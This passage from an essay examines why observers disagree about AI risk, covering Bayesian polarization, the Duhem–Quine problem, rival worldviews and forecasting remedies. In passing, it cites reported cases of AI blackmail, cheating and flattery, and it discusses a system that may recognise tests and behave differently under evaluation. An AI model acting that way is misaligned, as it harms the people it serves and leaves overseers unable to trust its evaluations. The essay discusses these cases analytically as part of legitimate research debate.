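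Jern and colleagues use the same idea to reinterpret a 1979 experiment. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study that found it deterred crime and one that found it didn't, and both groups became surer of their original opinions. This could be reasonable if each person thought that most experts disagreed with them and that experts' biases sometimes distorted their studies. In the researchers' example, the mixed evidence raises a supporter's confidence that the death penalty deters crime from 80% to about 88% and lowers an opponent's from 20% to about 12%.

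A 1991 study more closely resembles the dispute over AI incidents. Participants read about a real breakdown in nuclear technology that operators had safely contained. Supporters of nuclear power became surer that it was safe, and opponents surer that it was dangerous. Supporters may have expected breakdowns and judged the technology by whether people contained them, while opponents may have treated any breakdown as a sign of danger. Jern and colleagues argue that the results can't prove the participants irrational, though they don't claim to know that participants reasoned this way. Their own experiment suggests that people tend to update in the directions a Bayesian would.

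This defense is limited because standard Bayesian accounts can't justify polarization that people can predict, as Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization*. Under the averaging rule, the observers in the AI example may move apart, but neither can expect to become surer of their own side on average. Dorst argues that predictable polarization can be rational only when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that the right response to it isn't obvious. Researchers could therefore ask people which way they expect next year's news to move them. Someone who expects the news to strengthen their view whatever happens is either dealing with ambiguous evidence or reasoning badly.

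### Protecting a model from failed predictions

A model of AI risk rarely produces a prediction without auxiliary assumptions about timing, what a benchmark measures, and how governments will respond. A failed prediction therefore shows only that the model or at least one of the assumptions was wrong. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

When a prediction fails, Bayes' rule gives some guidance on whether to blame the model or an auxiliary assumption. Suppose someone gives a model a 50% chance of being true, and an event is certain if the model and one auxiliary assumption are both true but has a 50% chance otherwise. If the event doesn't happen, the model's probability falls to 33% if they had been 50% sure of the assumption, and to about 5% if they had been 95% sure. They can therefore blame the assumption and keep most of their confidence in the model only if they already doubted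 the assumption, which is a good reason to record those doubts beforehand.

A fair repair to a model after a failed prediction identifies the assumption that was wrong, offers evidence against it besides the failure, and makes a new prediction that could also fail. A repair that only excuses the failure and rules out nothing new strips the model of predictive content. Both sides of the AI debate have made, or left room for, both kinds of repair.

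Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. A different way of averaging gave 75% or 84%, but they considered it a worse guide. If the 65% pace continued, the takeoff they had placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This revision is fair because it quantifies the error and gives new dates that could prove wrong. It would be unfair to move the dates every year without losing any confidence in the model.

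Narayanan and Kapoor are harder to prove wrong on timing. They describe a world in which AI is far more advanced than today's and say they don't know what comes after it. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and colleagues complain that they couldn't get a date for this later stage. They guessed that it might be 50 to 100 years away, based on the gap between industrialization and electrification. Narayanan and Kapoor partly met this complaint when they later accepted the ten-year test in the Asterisk essay.

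Kokotajlo and colleagues brought their forecasts forward in April 2026 partly because of new data. But Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold for when AI could automate coding. He had required AI to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, and he reduced that to one-year tasks because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Lowering the threshold for that reason is fair only if he would have raised it after a disappointing model.

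That August, Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knows what length of task corresponds to automated coding. They added two measures, company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. Their forecast hardly changed, so the additions weren't meant to rescue it. But with three measures, they need to decide in advance what to conclude if the measures conflict.

On the other side, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, especially teams using simple automated tools. AI forecasters roughly matched skilled people in mid-2026, so this prediction could soon fail. But in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they also count AI among the tools that raise human ability. If the human team could use the winning AI forecaster, it could always match the AI's performance. For a fair test, both sides would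 have to agree beforehand on what counts as a simple tool.

Someone who predicted an AI disaster that never came can say that the warning led to policies that prevented it. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", which would allow them to blame a disaster on governments that ignored their advice. Either explanation could be correct. Each side could make its explanation testable by forecasting separately whether a disaster would happen with and without a particular policy. If governments didn't adopt the policy and no disaster followed, those who had predicted one couldn't credit the policy.

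Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the most serious accusation that a model has stopped making testable predictions. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they argue that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to predict how easily developers could make today's language models act friendly, then said their theory had always been compatible with this. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its aims because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that, by the same reasoning, a coworker's homemade cookies could be part of a plot to poison the office.

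The cookie comparison is weak in one respect. People dismiss the poisoning theory because they know from long experience of coworkers that such plots are extremely rare. Nobody has comparable experience of very capable AI, so this argument again depends partly on what people believed beforehand.

Barnett and colleagues' own theory should face the same test. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases of AI blackmail, cheating and flattery as evidence of "alien drives", and Barnett and colleagues reply that all of these behaviors are typically human. But almost any harmful act has a human precedent. Unless they say in advance what would count as an alien act, they too can fit any incident to their theory of human drives.

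How testable a model is also depends on which rival it is compared with. The view that AI will become highly capable and then kill everyone makes many predictions that could distinguish it from the view that highly capable AI is impossible, but far fewer that could distinguish it from the view that the same AI will arrive and cause no disaster. If two models give the same forecasts until very late, critics can't fairly blame only one of them for the lack of tests, though they can fairly object if one is compatible with every possible result.

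### Different worldviews

Narayanan and Kapoor describe "AI as normal technology" and "AI as impending superintelligence" as worldviews, each with its own assumptions, vocabulary, predictions, and ways of gathering and interpreting evidence. The parts of each worldview support one another, so Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a compromise that borrows from both may be inconsistent. They add that if their own view is wrong, it is probably wrong as a whole.

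Observers disagree partly because they read the word "normal" differently. *AI as Normal Technology*, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that began the exchange, counts both electricity and the internet as normal. A reader who takes the word to mean "unimpressive" will treat every striking AI result as a refutation. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing release should change anyone's opinion of their view, because their view is about how slowly AI's effects will arrive, however fast its capabilities advance.

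The two sides also disagree about which question divides them. Alexander and colleagues say their biggest disagreement is over self-improvement. They expect it within two to ten years and think it would make AI capable enough to overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Narayanan and Kapoor say self-improvement isn't a crux for them, because many of those limits lie outside the AI system. Yet they have conceded that self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong, which makes it a crux by the usual definition.

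The misunderstanding is mutual. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against a "singular, discontinuous moment" of self-improvement. Alexander and colleagues reply that they expect a continuous curve that becomes extremely steep, so the question is how steep the curve will get.

Their exchange about forecasting went wrong in a similar way. Alexander and colleagues asked why evolution should have made humans the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never attributed human ability to biology, and that people forecast well because of their tools, data and training. They had actually claimed that extra computation wouldn't give AI the decisive advantage in forecasting that it has in chess. Researchers could test this by giving an AI system and a trained team the same information, then checking whether the AI's scores keep improving as it gets more computation.

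Observers disagree even about how fast AI is spreading now. One study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor take the low hours as a sign that AI is spreading slowly. Alexander and colleagues doubt that hours matter much, because brief use can still be important. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. They also care most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armies, which an average over all workers could miss.

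Other figures are just as hard to reconcile. Alexander and colleagues cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The surveys probably differed in both their questions and the doctors they sampled. All these numbers are now old, but newer ones will lead to the same argument unless the two sides agree on whether to measure use by the number of users, the hours spent or the importance of the decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that each side seems to become more certain as the evidence accumulates.

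On November 10, 2026, the two camps published opposite readings of AI research. Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's estimates that the speedup due to AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace was rough, since METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times the historical rate. Kapoor and colleagues reported in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that expert reviewers had clearly rejected research papers produced by leading AI agents. Both findings can be correct, because the first is about overall speed and the second is about open-ended research. It would be useful to see whether progress keeps accelerating while reviewers keep rejecting the papers.

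The deepest disagreement may be over whether a probability of AI catastrophe means anything. Narayanan and Kapoor think such numbers have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. Alexander and colleagues reply that forecasts of nuclear war have much the same problem. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Alexander and colleagues accept that AI is harder to forecast but see this as a difference of degree.

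It is unclear how much of the disagreement worldviews explain. The best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's account is a few exchanges in which each side misread the other, and both sides have an interest in how readers see those exchanges. Narayanan and Kapoor also say their economic and safety arguments overlap so little that someone could accept one set and reject the other. This suggests that the beliefs within a worldview are less closely connected than their general description implies.

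The institute's 2023 study provides independent evidence, as it considered broad differences in worldview as one possible explanation for the disagreement between its two groups. 80,000 Hours reports that skeptics generally saw the world as more resilient to catastrophe and that the groups differed on how well humanity could coordinate and regulate AI. These beliefs would affect how a person interprets almost any AI incident. But the skeptics still gave a 30% chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI over the next thousand years, so they don't dismiss the danger altogether.

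### Peers, careers and incentives

Some disagreement may have little to do with evidence about AI. People often defer to colleagues they respect, which can make a group look better informed than it is. Suppose ten researchers each report that what they have seen doubles the odds of catastrophe. An observer could multiply the odds by 1,024 if each relied on separate evidence, but only by two if nine of them were trusting the tenth. Asking people for a forecast before and after they hear other people's forecasts would show how much they defer.

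Selection can have a similar effect even if nobody changes their mind. If a tenth of computer science students fear an AI catastrophe, and those students are ten times as likely as the rest to go into AI safety, then about 53% of safety researchers will have had that fear before they started. A survey would find that many safety researchers are worried, but this wouldn't show that studying AI safety makes people worried. Companies that build AI may attract optimists in the same way. Researchers could separate selection from learning by surveying people before they enter a field and following them for several years.

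Observers also have different incentives. Barnett and colleagues run an AI company, and their essay begins by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their framework into a book, and *AI 2027* is known for its dramatic scenario. All of them have something to lose by admitting a basic mistake, although the *AI 2027* writers have published forecast changes in both directions. A better way to test the effect of incentives would be to see whether people's forecasts change when their stakes do, for example after they leave a company or sell its shares.

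Direct evidence on these causes is weak. Selection seems to matter, since many of the experts in the 2022 tournament and the later interviews came from communities where concern about AI is common, but these samples don't show how much of the disagreement it explains. The tournament organizers' explanation is that people seek confirming evidence when poor scores are less likely to embarrass them. That fits the more extreme long-range forecasts, but so would a sincere belief that the danger is far off.

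Research on other subjects gives some reason to suspect motivated reasoning. Jern and colleagues describe studies, including one on the assassination of John F. Kennedy, in which only people with strong opinions moved further apart after reading arguments on both sides. Their Bayesian models can't explain why people with weak opinions didn't move apart too. But the political scientist Bullock concludes from formal models of learning that disagreement among partisans is never clear evidence of bias.

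### Remedies and the evidence for them

The simplest remedy is for both sides to write down, before an event, how likely it is under each model. If their likelihoods match, they differ only in their prior beliefs and can stop arguing about what the event means. Otherwise, they know to discuss the likelihoods. They should also record how much they trust the measure and any other assumption they might later blame. The 2023 forecasts about a famous mathematical proof protect both groups from a charge of hindsight, but they haven't brought their views closer together.

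People who doubt that catastrophe has a meaningful probability can still estimate how likely a particular test result is by 2028, first if their model is right and then if the rival model is right, without giving either model a probability. A third person could then combine these likelihoods with their own starting odds.

Agreeing on a judge in advance solves the narrower problem of disagreement about whether something happened. It would have helped with the joint forecast that AI wouldn't "independently discover new science", since a panel could have decided whether mathematics counted. But Ann and Ben agreed on how often the alarm went off, so no judge of the tests could have settled their dispute.

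Forecasting combinations of events is more promising for disagreements about what an event means. In the example of the flawless test record, each observer would give one forecast for a system that recognizes tests and another for a system that doesn't. A flawless record would raise both observers' forecasts in the first case and lower them in the second. This would show that their opposite updates came from disagreeing about whether the system recognizes tests, which researchers can investigate. Superforecasters considered 16 combinations of events in 2024, which showed that people can make such forecasts, but nobody has tested whether doing so reduces disagreement between rival camps.

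Molly suggests that people should also forecast each other's cruxes. Someone who expects institutions to matter most would give probabilities for questions chosen by someone who thinks mainly about AI's abilities, and vice versa. They could then see whether they disagree about how likely the events are, how much each one matters, or which events belong together. This would help when worldviews differ, because each person has to reason from the other's.

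The evidence for this idea is very thin. At a 2023 forecasting event, half the people in a room and a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 wrote cruxes for difficult questions. The other half judged the cruxes by making forecasts, without knowing which ones the AI had written. On average, they rated the AI's cruxes as more informative than the people's. Molly calls it a very small tournament, and it tested how well people and AI write questions, but not whether exchanging those questions leads to agreement.

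Narayanan and Kapoor prefer moderated conversations, and say they have had eight to ten in a year with good success. Participants can ask basic questions in private and edit the conversation before anyone else sees it. The joint essay in Asterisk shows that opponents who talk at length can agree on much about the near future and policy. Neither result shows that talking reduces disagreement about catastrophe, and months of written debate in the 2022 tournament barely reduced it.

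Narayanan and Kapoor also want better measurement of the present. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system that shows when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. Kapoor and colleagues also plan to repeat their tests of open-ended research as models improve. These measurements would do more to settle the dispute if the *AI 2027* writers helped choose the thresholds and both camps predicted the results.

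A controlled trial could show which of these remedies work. Researchers could pair concerned forecasters with skeptical ones and randomly assign each pair to one of three groups before a series of events. One group would only forecast the events, another would also write down likelihoods, and the last would forecast combinations and use each other's cruxes. After each result, everyone would say how much it had changed their views and why. The researchers could then compare the groups on how much the two forecasters in each pair disagreed about what the results meant, and whether their forecasts of catastrophe had converged in log-odds.
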